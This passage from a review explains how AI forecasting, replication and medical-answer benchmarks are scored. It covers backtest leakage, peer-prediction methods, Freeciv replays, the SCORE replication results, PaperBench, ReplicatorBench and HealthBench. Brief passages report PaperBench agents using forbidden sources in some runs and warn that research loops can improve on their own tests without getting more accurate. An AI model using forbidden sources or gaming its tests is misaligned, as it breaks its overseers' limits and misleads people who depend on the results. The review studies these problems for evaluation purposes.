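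Murphy's audit relied on a model's verdicts. *OracleProto* (2026), another backtesting system, had people check a similar audit. A model flagged 137 of 10,000 retained results as leaks, and the human reviewers confirmed all of them. They also checked 1,000 of the results that the model had passed and found no leaks. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean about 30 more leaks and an overall rate of 1.7% instead of 1.4%. Even a single leak can reveal the answer to a question, as in an example from *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), which describes a similar system. The question was which film would top the US box office. The filter missed a date in a page's address, so one line of the search results named *Hoppers*, the correct answer.

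Filtering search results doesn't stop a model from using what it remembers. *TEMPO* (2026) trains a model to use only evidence from before a cutoff date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the model's explanation into separate claims and keeps only those it can date to before the cutoff. But Murphy points out that a model's memory can influence its forecast without appearing in its explanation.

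Another approach is to accept that some leakage will occur and estimate how much it improved the score. The usual check is whether a model does better on questions that resolved before its training cutoff than on later ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is misleading. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points. A model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff, and this produces the same pattern as a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this knowledge from leakage, however many questions there are.

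Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose an honest forecast would have been 30%, and the event happened. The honest Brier score is 0.49. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 65%, the score falls to 0.1225. That is 75% of the improvement the model would get from remembering the answer perfectly. In general, if the forecast moves a fraction w of the distance to the outcome, the score falls by w(2 − w) times the honest score.

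To test this, the researchers trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that only one copy received inserted documents that gave the outcomes of past questions. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted these gains fairly well but overestimated them on the hardest questions.

Correcting a real model's score requires an outside reference, such as a similar model that can't have seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers to past questions with forecasts that related models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), which suggests a leak. A comparison with other companies' models put the drop at only 0.034, which was not significant. They found no significant leakage in the other models they tested,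 but those tests could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 or more, about three times the gap between AI and superforecasters in late 2025.

Backtests are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for claiming that it matches human forecasters. Both versions can answer the same questions, which matters because question difficulty explained 62% of the variation in Murphy's scores. But a change that makes an agent search more may seem to help only because the agent finds more leaks. FutureSearch treats live tournaments as its "test of record".

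### Questions that never get a usable answer

A backtest doesn't help with a question such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Conditional questions are often unanswerable too. If the hospital never switches to drug B, nobody can score a forecast of how many strokes its patients would have had after a switch.

Even a conditional forecast that resolves may not answer the question people care about, which is usually causal. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use the example of mask mandates. Suppose a severe and a mild epidemic are equally likely. Without a mandate, the severe one would kill 400,000 people and the mild one 100,000, and a mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either case. The government would impose a mandate with 80% probability in a severe epidemic and 20% in a mild one. Then the correct conditional forecasts are:

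- with a mandate, 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 306,000 deaths
- without a mandate, 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 160,000 deaths

The mandate saves lives in both epidemics, but the forecast number of deaths is nearly twice as high with a mandate as without one, because a mandate is a sign that the epidemic is severe.

Alexander reports that forecasting experts have suggested AI systems could build causal forecasts from many conditional ones. For example, a system would forecast deaths with and without a mandate at each level of severity, then compare the two forecasts for each level. Ten yes-or-no factors would require 1,024 combinations, too many for people but feasible for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has shown how well it works. The method would fail if the system left out a factor that affects both the policy and the result.

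Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to suppose that the government imposes the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. That makes the question clear, but no future event can settle it, so the forecasters need some other reason to be accurate.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Ordinary scoring still works when only a few of the answers can be checked. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of asking people whether ten studies will replicate when perhaps only one replication will be run. As long as each forecast has some chance of being checked, people can expect their best score by reporting what they believe.

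Reciprocal scoring is meant for cases where no check is possible. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each person for being close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same research.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that careless answers can earn the same reward as careful ones. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say 0, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Whichever number they all choose, none of them gains by changing it alone. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work, and expect careful people to reach the same answer, their only sensible choice is to do serious work too.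 The method therefore depends on recruiting people with good records and reputations to protect.

Forecasters also have a reason to leave out information that only they have. Karger and colleagues reply that if each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But one person's discovery barely moves the team's median unless that person persuades the others. A mistake that both teams share is harder to fix, because a forecaster who knows better loses money by correcting it.

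In a randomised experiment, 1,284 people forecast the answers to ten questions, on topics such as the weather, share prices and Covid cases, less than a month ahead. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for those with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, those rewarded for accuracy did better than those under reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

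This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the answers of 17 superforecasters, not each other's. The organisers rewarded the superforecasters for accuracy in the usual way. The experiment shows that people work hard to match a panel they believe is accurate, but it didn't test what happens when two panels have only each other as a guide. In a second study, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US Covid deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but that doesn't mean either team was right.

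Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes the same method for scenarios so distant that ordinary scoring would come too late. Forecasters also have the least evidence that the other team is accurate on these questions.

Bayesian truth serum tries to remove the reward for following the majority. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed giving high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. Everyone gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The score has two parts:

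score = ln(actual share of your answer / predicted share of your answer) + Σ actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)

The predicted share in the first part is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The sum in the second part runs over all possible answers and rewards accurate predictions of the group's answers.

Suppose ten experts say whether a research direction will produce a useful method within twenty years. Four say yes and six say no, and all ten predicted that 25% of the panel would say yes and 75% would say no. The first part of the score is ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47 for those who said yes and ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22 for those who said no. The second part is the same for everyone, 0.4 × ln(0.25 / 0.40) + 0.6 × ln(0.75 / 0.60) = −0.05. Each expert in the minority therefore scores 0.42, and each in the majority scores −0.28.

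Answering honestly can raise an expert's score because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the direction is promising will expect more yes answers than a sceptic would, and so will expect the group to underestimate how common that answer is. But the rule compares reports only with other reports. If all ten experts swapped yes and no in both their answers and their predictions, each expert's score would stay the same, so the scores can't show whether a panel was honest or coordinated on the opposite answer.

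A journal editor could use peer prediction to score two reviewers. The editor uses one reviewer's verdict to calculate how likely the other is to recommend publication, then scores the first reviewer on how well that probability predicted the second's actual verdict. To do this, the editor has to know how often papers are good and how reviewers form their opinions. Lehmann notes that reviewers who reject everything can score at least as well as honest ones.

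In 2014, Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction by having people play a simple game repeatedly for money. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while people who received a flat fee were more truthful. The test was harsh because the game made coordination unusually easy and telling the truth took no effort. Still, after reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet.

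In most tests of Bayesian truth serum, researchers tell participants that honesty will maximise their reward but don't explain why, so the results don't show whether the rule itself works. In one experiment, people making real donations gave 44% of their earnings to charity, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. The hypothetical figure was 47% among people who were told that honesty would maximise their reward. That is a large improvement, but any scoring rule that participants trusted would probably have produced it. These experiments also used people, so they are weak evidence about panels of language models, which may share errors because they learned from much of the same text.

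### Looking for contradictions

Logical consistency checks need no outcome and no second forecaster. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. An event can't be more likely by 2027 than by 2030, and two events can't be more likely together than either one alone. Conditional forecasts must also be consistent with the overall forecast. If a system gives a patient a 12% chance of a stroke on drug A and 8% on drug B, and the patient will take one of the two, its overall forecast must lie between 8% and 12%.

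If a system's forecasts contradict each other, we know they could have been better. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that a trial will find fewer strokes on drug B and, when asked separately, a 45% chance that it won't. Subtracting 7.5 points from each to bring the total to 100% gives 62.5% and 37.5%. If the trial finds fewer strokes, this lowers the sum of the two Brier scores (lower is better) from 0.2925 to 0.2813. If it doesn't, the sum falls from 0.7925 to 0.7813. The improvement is the same either way, so we can recommend the correction before the trial ends.

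But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A system that answers 10% and 90% passes the same check as one that answers 90% and 10%. A developer could also train a system to give consistent answers without teaching it anything about strokes. So failing a check is much stronger evidence that a system's forecasts are wrong than passing is that they're right.

### Replaying a simulated world

Causal questions are hard to score because history happens only once, but researchers can restart a computer game from the same point as often as they like. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations compete. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) introduced the method in June with a single continuation of each game. In November, an expanded version of the same name (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) replayed each game 1,000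 times.

The researchers ran eight games with five computer-controlled civilisations and stopped each at turn 60. They gave language models a written report of the game so far and asked about events up to turn 210. Then they replayed the rest of the game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happened in 300 of the replays, its probability was about 30%, and a forecast of 40% had an error of (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. A real event has only one outcome, so the same forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.16 or 0.36, depending mostly on luck. Replays remove nearly all of that luck, so researchers can learn much more from each question.

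For a conditional question, researchers count only the replays in which the condition came true. If it held in 400 replays and the event followed in 240 of them, the right answer is 60%. For a causal question, they can change one thing at the starting point and compare the replays with and without the change. Freeciv allows this, but the November study used the game only for conditional questions. It tested causal questions in a disease simulator, by vaccinating part of the population on day 21.

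The 24 models did poorly on Freeciv's conditional questions. When told that something had happened, they usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and their accuracy didn't improve on average. None beat a simple baseline that ignored the new fact, though the baseline had the advantage of using averages from other games, which the models never saw. The models did better on vaccination, where all 23 in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. That task was easier in one respect, because the prompt included how well the vaccine worked.

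Replays also make it possible to study rare events, which contribute little to ordinary Brier scores. In a city simulator, every model overestimated the probability of these events, with average forecasts of 5% to 30% when the average probability was 1.5%. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting available for most models, so all these results may understate what the models can do.

Part of the error was also unavoidable, because the replays start from the complete state of the game while the models are given only a report. But in the disease simulator, a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the report beat 17 of the 24 models on outbreaks without a vaccine, so most of the models could have done better, at least on those outbreaks.

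There is some evidence that performance in simulations carries over to real forecasting. Models' rankings in simulations had a correlation of 0.90 with their rankings on FutureEval, but only 0.37 with those on ForecastBench. Much of this may reflect general ability, since the correlations were no longer clearly different from zero after adjusting for it. Models also set some estimates too low in both simulated and real settings. When they gave a number that the outcome should exceed at most 25% of the time, the outcome exceeded it 56% of the time in Freeciv at the longest range and 82% of the time for historical US measles cases 20 weeks ahead. This is only one matching error in one real setting, and nobody has yet shown that training on simulations improves real forecasts.

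Alexander argues that accuracy may drop by a similar amount in Freeciv and in the world as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal, even though the world is harder to predict. If so, the game could test whether a model confuses "deaths will be high if there is a mask mandate" with "a mask mandate causes deaths", but not whether it knows how well masks work. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another test based on Freeciv, warns that good performance does not validate policy recommendations for human societies. A simulated hospital would have the same limit, because its programmers would decide how many strokes drug B prevents.

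## Replication of claimed results

To find out how many strokes drug B prevents, someone has to study patients, and other people can then check what that person claims to have found. There are three ways to check the blood pressure report's claim that drug B works especially well in patients over seventy:

| Check | Data | Analysis | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same | Same | Did the report state its results correctly? |
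| Robustness | Same | Other reasonable choices | Would another analyst have concluded the same? |
| Replication | New | As close as possible | Does the effect appear in other patients? |

A robustness check might set the age limit at 65, or treat patients who left the trial early differently.

A claim can pass one check and fail another. A claim based on a fluke in the data can pass both a reproduction and a robustness check, because both use data from the same patients. A typing error in the report will make the reproduction fail, even if drug B helps older patients everywhere.

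The best evidence on how often published claims pass these checks comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers took part, drawing claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. They reported the main results in three *Nature* papers in April 2026. Nearly all of the research they examined predates language models, so the results show how reliable this kind of ground truth is for ordinary human work.

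### Checks on the same data

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, counted a claim as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the original paper. They counted it as approximately reproduced if the statistics were within 15% of the original values and p-values were within 0.05.

Most of the 600 papers in the sample were not tested, because data were available for only 24% of them. Miske and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers, including some for which they rebuilt the data from other sources. About 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. When the authors had shared both data and code, 77% reproduced precisely, according to the Center for Open Science. When analysts had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources such as census files, only 11% did. A failed reproduction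 may therefore mean only that the paper left out a step.

The tested papers also weren't typical, since more than half of the political science papers had data available, compared with about 3% in education. The team confirmed precise results for the equivalent of 77 papers, or 13% of the original 600.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave the data to at least five analysts per claim, who chose their own methods. This produced 504 reanalyses. Only 34% came within 0.05 of the original effect in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, and 57% came within 0.20. But 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite.

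The share of reanalyses that reached the same conclusion is much higher because analysts can agree that an effect exists but disagree about its size. The median original effect was 0.43. A reanalysis that found 0.35 would fall outside the narrow tolerance but would probably support the same claim.

In 34 of the 100 studies, every analyst upheld the claim. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would have agreed on only about 22% of claims (0.74⁵). Some claims therefore seem to hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depend heavily on who does it. Results from experiments held up better than those from observational studies, which is a reason for caution when an AI system analyses existing hospital records. Results from larger samples held up no better, and analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original results.

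These figures may be too favourable to the typical paper. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they couldn't get and studies whose results they had failed to reproduce. The analysts also saw the original papers, which could have biased them towards the published answer, though some may have wanted to find something different.

### Replication with new data

People who replicate a study first have to decide what counts as the same test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim. To limit disputes like this, the paper's replication teams sent their plans to reviewers,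 including an original author if one agreed, and registered the plans before starting.

The teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers. The usual criterion for replication is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, and 49.3% of papers met it (95% interval 43.8% to 54.7%). For another 9.7%, the replication gave a significant result that went against the original pattern. Each paper counted once, with its claims weighted equally.

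The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

Some of this decline would have happened even if every original researcher had been careful. SCORE chose only positive results to replicate, and a study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to get a positive result. A new study of the same effect is unlikely to overestimate it by as much.

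The smaller effects also make the replications less decisive than their reported power suggests. Tyner and colleagues report a median statistical power of 99.6%, so a typical replication would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the published one. But if the true correlation is only 0.10 (the median in the replications), a replication with 556 participants (the median per claim) would get a significant result only about 66% of the time, even though the effect is real.

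### Why the replication rate depends on the criterion

Tyner and colleagues scored the same replications by thirteen criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Six of the criteria show most of that range:

| A paper replicates if | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The original effect is inside the replication's 95% interval | 28.6% |
| The replication's effect is inside the original's 95% interval | 38.6% |
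| The replication is significant in the same direction | 49.3% |
| The replication's effect is inside a range that allows for error in both studies | 51.2% |
| The replication doesn't rule out an effect that the original could have had a 33% chance of detecting | 69.3% |
| Both studies combined give a significant result in the original direction | 74.8% |

Not every criterion could be used for every paper, so some of the variation comes from differences between the sets of papers. Most of it probably comes from differences in what the criteria measure.

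For example, suppose a study of 100 students finds a correlation of 0.30 between sleep and exam marks. Three teams try to replicate it:

| Replication | Correlation (95% interval) | Significant? | Interval includes 0.30? | Significant when combined with original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 students | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.20) | Yes | No | Yes |
| 40 students | 0.20 (−0.12 to 0.48) | No | Yes | Yes |
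| 100 students | 0.00 (−0.20 to 0.20) | No | No | Yes |

The team with 600 students finds a relationship, but a much weaker one than the original study reported, so its replication passes the significance test and fails the interval test. The team with 40 students fails the significance test and passes the interval test because its estimate is too imprecise to rule out either 0 or the original result of 0.30. A careless replication can therefore pass the interval test just because its sample is small.

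The third team finds no relationship, but its result still counts as a success when combined with the original, because the original finding was strong enough to keep the average significant. SCORE picked only positive original results, so the combined test was bound to favor success.

The researchers' own judgments of whether a replication succeeded had a correlation of 0.98 with statistical significance, so they nearly always matched the significance test and didn't provide an independent measure. Tyner and colleagues say that no single criterion for success is generally accepted.

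*Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) tested seven of these methods in a numerical study based on SCORE's sample sizes. It found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a reliable verdict. For a true correlation of 0.1, methods that compare the two studies' conclusions did well only when the replication had about 2,200 participants. The paper advises against using the replication's confidence interval as a test at all, which is the criterion behind the 28.6%.

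They prefer to estimate the size of the effect from the original study and the replication together, correcting for the fact that the originals were selected for positive results. For SCORE, the corrected estimates were much closer to the replication estimates than to the original ones. Depending on the method, the combined evidence ruled out a zero effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases. Many claims that "failed" to replicate are therefore probably true but exaggerated.

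A replication is a more reliable reference for the size of an effect than for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the finding replicated. If a company announced that 75% of its AI system's findings had replicated, we would need to know which criterion it used and whether it chose that criterion before seeing the results. From the same replications, SCORE could have reported a success rate close to 75% or one less than half as high, depending on the criterion.

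### AI agents that repeat published work

Most tests of AI and replication measure whether an agent can repeat research that people have already published. The difficulty depends largely on what the agent is given. CORE-Bench, which covers 90 papers, supplies the original code and data. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* declared the benchmark solved after a run with Claude Opus 4.5.

In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to write all the code for the experiments in one of 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent receives only the paper and some clarifications from the paper's authors. It can use the internet but may not look at the authors' code. When it finishes, the organisers copy its code to a fresh machine and run it there, so the agent can't get credit for typing in the published numbers.

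Each paper has a rubric, written with one of its authors, that breaks the work into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. Some cover whether the code looks right, some whether it ran and some whether the results match the paper. A language-model judge marks each requirement, and the score is a weighted average. If an experiment has a weight of 1 for the code, 1 for running it and 2 for matching the result, an agent whose correct code crashes would score 25% on it.

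By SCORE's definitions, this is closer to reproduction than to replication, because the agent repeats the described analysis and usually doesn't need a new sample. A high score means the agent can rebuild the experiment, but the paper's claim may not hold on other data.

In the first results, from April 2025, the best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts per paper. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6% on the same papers. When the test graded only the code, o1 scored 43.4%, so it was much better at writing plausible code than at getting the results. Starace and colleagues found that agents had used forbidden sources in 10 of 646 runs, and scored those runs 0.

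Those models are long out of date. The *PaperBench* page on the score tracker LLM Stats lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That is well above the 2025 human score, but the two figures may not be comparable. The human score covers only three papers, and the 63.5% may come from PaperBench's easier version, which grades only code.

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor, tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best averaged 59.08% with partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%). All ten together fully reproduced 22. The agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but were weakest at validating the results. An agent can therefore score 59% while rarely fully reproducing a task, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether a particular claim is true.

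*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to replication in SCORE's sense. It uses 39 claims that SCORE teams had already tested, of which 20 had replicated and 19 had not. The mix matters because an agent that always reports success would get 51% on this benchmark, but a perfect score on one made up only of sound papers.

The agent reads the original paper, searches the web for new data, plans and runs the analysis, and decides whether the claim replicated. The benchmark divides this work into 3,128 checkpoints, and a language-model judge grades most of them against the records of the human teams.

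Finding the data was the hardest part. In the 19 cases where the human team had used data from the web, the best agents found at least one of the right sources 63% of the time but all of them only 16% of the time (3 cases). An agent that failed could still go on to the later stages, because the organisers supplied the human team's data for those stages and, in the main test, the team's code as well.

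When given the same data and code as the human teams, an agent using GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict in 76.9% of cases (30 of 39). With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 87%. The agent was reusing the teams' materials, so this part of the test is a reproduction of a replication. It could still make mistakes when translating the code into Python or reading the output. Its agreement with the human teams fell when it had to write the code itself.

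The human verdicts are also a weaker reference than an answer key. Each is based on the significance criterion, usually applied to a single replication. An agent that ran a larger study and got a more accurate answer could lose points for disagreeing with the human verdict.

GPT-5 is also several generations old. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research agents, reports that such results become outdated quickly. On one test of scientific work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Current models would probably do better on ReplicatorBench too, but 19 of its 39 cases were experiments for which the human teams had to collect new data, and running code faster won't help models recruit participants.

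### Checking what an AI claims to have found

An agent that replicates a published paper has a known result to aim for. When an AI system claims a new discovery, there is no known result to compare it with, so someone has to test the claim to find out whether it is true, even if the system scores well on PaperBench.

In mathematics, a computer can do much of this work. A program such as Lean, which checked OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, can confirm every step of a proof without new data. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, gives this as the reason the strongest claims of autonomous discovery had come from mathematics and computation rather than physics, chemistry or biology.

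There are few independent checks of AI results in other sciences. One examined Kosmos, an AI system that carries out long research projects by analysing data and reading the literature. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three of its radiation biology hypotheses against datasets from cells and patients. The researchers found the system promising but flawed, and concluded that people should audit such systems rather than treat them as fully autonomous.

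This is a useful model for testing an AI scientist, but three hypotheses are far too few to estimate a success rate. Even if all three had held up, the system's true success rate could plausibly have been as low as 37%, because a system with that rate would get all three right about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

*Kosmos* (2025) describes a broader check, in which the system's developers asked expert scientists to mark a sample of its statements as supported, refuted or "unsure". If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the developers clarified it or added information and asked the expert to decide. This is reasonable for finding out whether the underlying claim is right, but users receive the unclear version, so the check may overstate how reliable the reports are in practice. It also relied on the developers' own sample, so it isn't a substitute for a check by an outside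 team with new data.

The lack of such tests seems to be widespread. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, found that developers release code more often than they provide evidence that anyone has verified the system's claims. Many systems run in a loop, proposing an idea, testing it and using the result to choose the next one. Among those built on language models, the survey found none for which outsiders had shown that the internal test tracks the truth. Such a system could score better on its own test with every cycle without producing more accurate findings.

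AI could make reproduction much easier than it was in SCORE, because a system can automatically save its data, its code and a record of every step. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends rerunning computational results from such records, and argues that review by another language model isn't enough.

Replication matters more when AI generates hypotheses, because AI can produce far more of them than people can. Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Its tests detect 80% of true effects and give false positives for 5% of false hypotheses. The system will report about 8 true findings and 50 false ones, so about 14% of its findings will be true.

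Suppose an independent team tests all 58 findings on new data, with the same 80% chance of detecting a true effect. A false finding has a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction. About 6.4 true findings and 1.2 false ones will replicate, so 84% of the findings that replicate will be true. Replicating each finding once can therefore reduce a mostly false list to a mostly true one, though it can't settle whether any particular finding is true.

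This works only if the new data are independent and the team fixes its analysis in advance. If the system can try several analyses on the new data and report the best, many more false findings will pass. *Autonomous Research Agents* suggests registering AI-generated hypotheses in a shared record before testing them. The example also shows why SCORE's 49% can't be used to predict the replication rate for AI-produced findings. The rate depends on how many of the tested ideas were true, and an AI system may choose its ideas very differently from a sociologist.

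### What replication cannot settle

A claim can replicate and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose doctors tend to give drug B to their healthier older patients. These patients would have fewer strokes even if the drug did nothing, and the same pattern would appear in the records of every hospital where doctors did this. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication can share such flaws. A failed replication is also hard to interpret, because the new team may have been unlucky, made a mistake or studied people for whom the effect is smaller.

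Replicating a result also doesn't measure its importance. Drug B might reliably lower blood pressure, but by too little to prevent any strokes. A large enough study would confirm the effect every time, and the hospital would still have no reason to switch.

Replication rates also don't measure originality. A system that only restated well-known findings would have an excellent replication rate, so developers who rewarded their systems for that rate would encourage safe and obvious claims. Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the best rate, and that researchers who explore unlikely ideas should expect many false leads and an occasional large success. A hospital choosing a treatment would want a much higher rate than a laboratory looking for new treatments.

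Many claims will never be replicated because it would take too much time or money. SCORE had 1,500 eligible papers, but teams started replications for only 198 and finished 164. They chose papers partly for feasibility, so the results are less informative about expensive research. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) suggests that recent machine-learning papers are harder to replicate partly because an agent may have to repeat a large experiment at a smaller scale. If the smaller version fails, the original claim may still be true at full scale.

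The same problem would affect the hospital's large trial of drug B. If it took years and thousands of patients, nobody may be willing to pay for another. Other analysts could still reproduce its results and test their robustness, but doctors would have to judge whether the trial measured the right things and whether its results justify a switch.

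## Medical answers graded by physicians

HealthBench is a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in May 2025. TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it, and that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria. Each conversation ends with a question from the user, which a model answers.

The doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, and a language model, GPT-4.1, grades the replies against it. Doctors graded only a sample of replies themselves, and those grades show how much doctors agree with each other.

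### From criteria to a score

Conversations have an average of about ten criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Criteria for things a reply should avoid have negative values. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public version of the test, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. Another 16% concern how well the reply responds to the user's situation, 8% communication and 4% following instructions.

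The score for a reply is:

score = points from all criteria met / total points of the positive criteria

Suppose a woman writes that her 72-year-old father started a new blood pressure drug last week and now feels dizzy when he stands up. The model replies that these drugs often cause dizziness and that he should stand up slowly. It tells her to call an ambulance if he faints or has chest pain. It also says he can stop taking the tablets until he feels better. With an invented rubric, the grading might look like this:

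| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to get emergency help | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Asks which drug and dose he takes | 7 | No | 0 |
| Explains that blood pressure drugs can cause dizziness | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises him to stand up slowly | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Tells him to stop the drug without asking his doctor | −9 | Yes | −9 |
| Uses medical terms without explaining them | −3 | No | 0 |

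The reply earns 8 of 24 possible points, or 0.33. Without the bad advice, it would have scored 17/24, or 0.71. A reply that only told him to stop the drug would score −9/24, or −0.38. HealthBench allows negative scores for single conversations and limits only the overall average to between 0 and 1. A blank reply scores 0, whereas the Scale AI formula described earlier gives it some credit.

Because the points add up, useful content can make up for dangerous advice in the score. If the model had also asked about the drug and dose, its reply would have scored 15/24, or 0.63. A doctor might well prefer a reply that only explained the dizziness and advised him to stand up slowly, but that reply would score 9/24, or 0.38.

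Longer replies also have more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports scores adjusted for length. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 1,760 characters, so the adjustment raised its score from 56.9 to 58.3.

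### Current scores and the human baseline

Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13 out of 100 on HealthBench, according to Inspect Evals. Those who could use OpenAI's models from September 2024 scored 31. Those who could use the April 2025 models scored 48, while the models alone scored 49, so by this measure the physicians no longer improved on the models' replies.

The score of 13 doesn't show that doctors give bad advice, because a doctor who writes three sentences can't meet ten criteria, and in a clinic could have asked the patient questions. Working conditions also affect the quality of replies. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, collected new replies from physicians who had plenty of time and free access to reference works. The results suggest that physicians in these conditions can write better replies than doctors routinely give online.

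OpenAI now recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. The Decoder reports that physicians scored 43.7 on it, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 64.7 after adjustment for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI built the test, ran the Claude models itself and graded their replies with GPT-5.4, so outside confirmation of this ranking would be useful. OpenAI has since developed a mental health test with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, which it describes in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

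Scores on the original HealthBench have stopped rising. OpenAI earlier reported 32.0 for GPT-4o, 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. Astra scored 56.9, below both o3 and GPT-5, probably because of shorter replies or different test settings rather than worse medical knowledge. In the Astra system card, five recent OpenAI models differ by at most 2.5 points on HealthBench but by up to 12.9 points on HealthBench Professional.

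OpenAI thinks the best models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on HealthBench, above which scores mostly reflect flaws in the test. It found that gains on the Professional version predicted gains on its other medical tests much better than gains on the original did. A ceiling well below 100 is plausible, because a rubric can contain demands that another competent doctor wouldn't make. How serious this problem is depends on how often doctors disagree.

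### How often physicians agree

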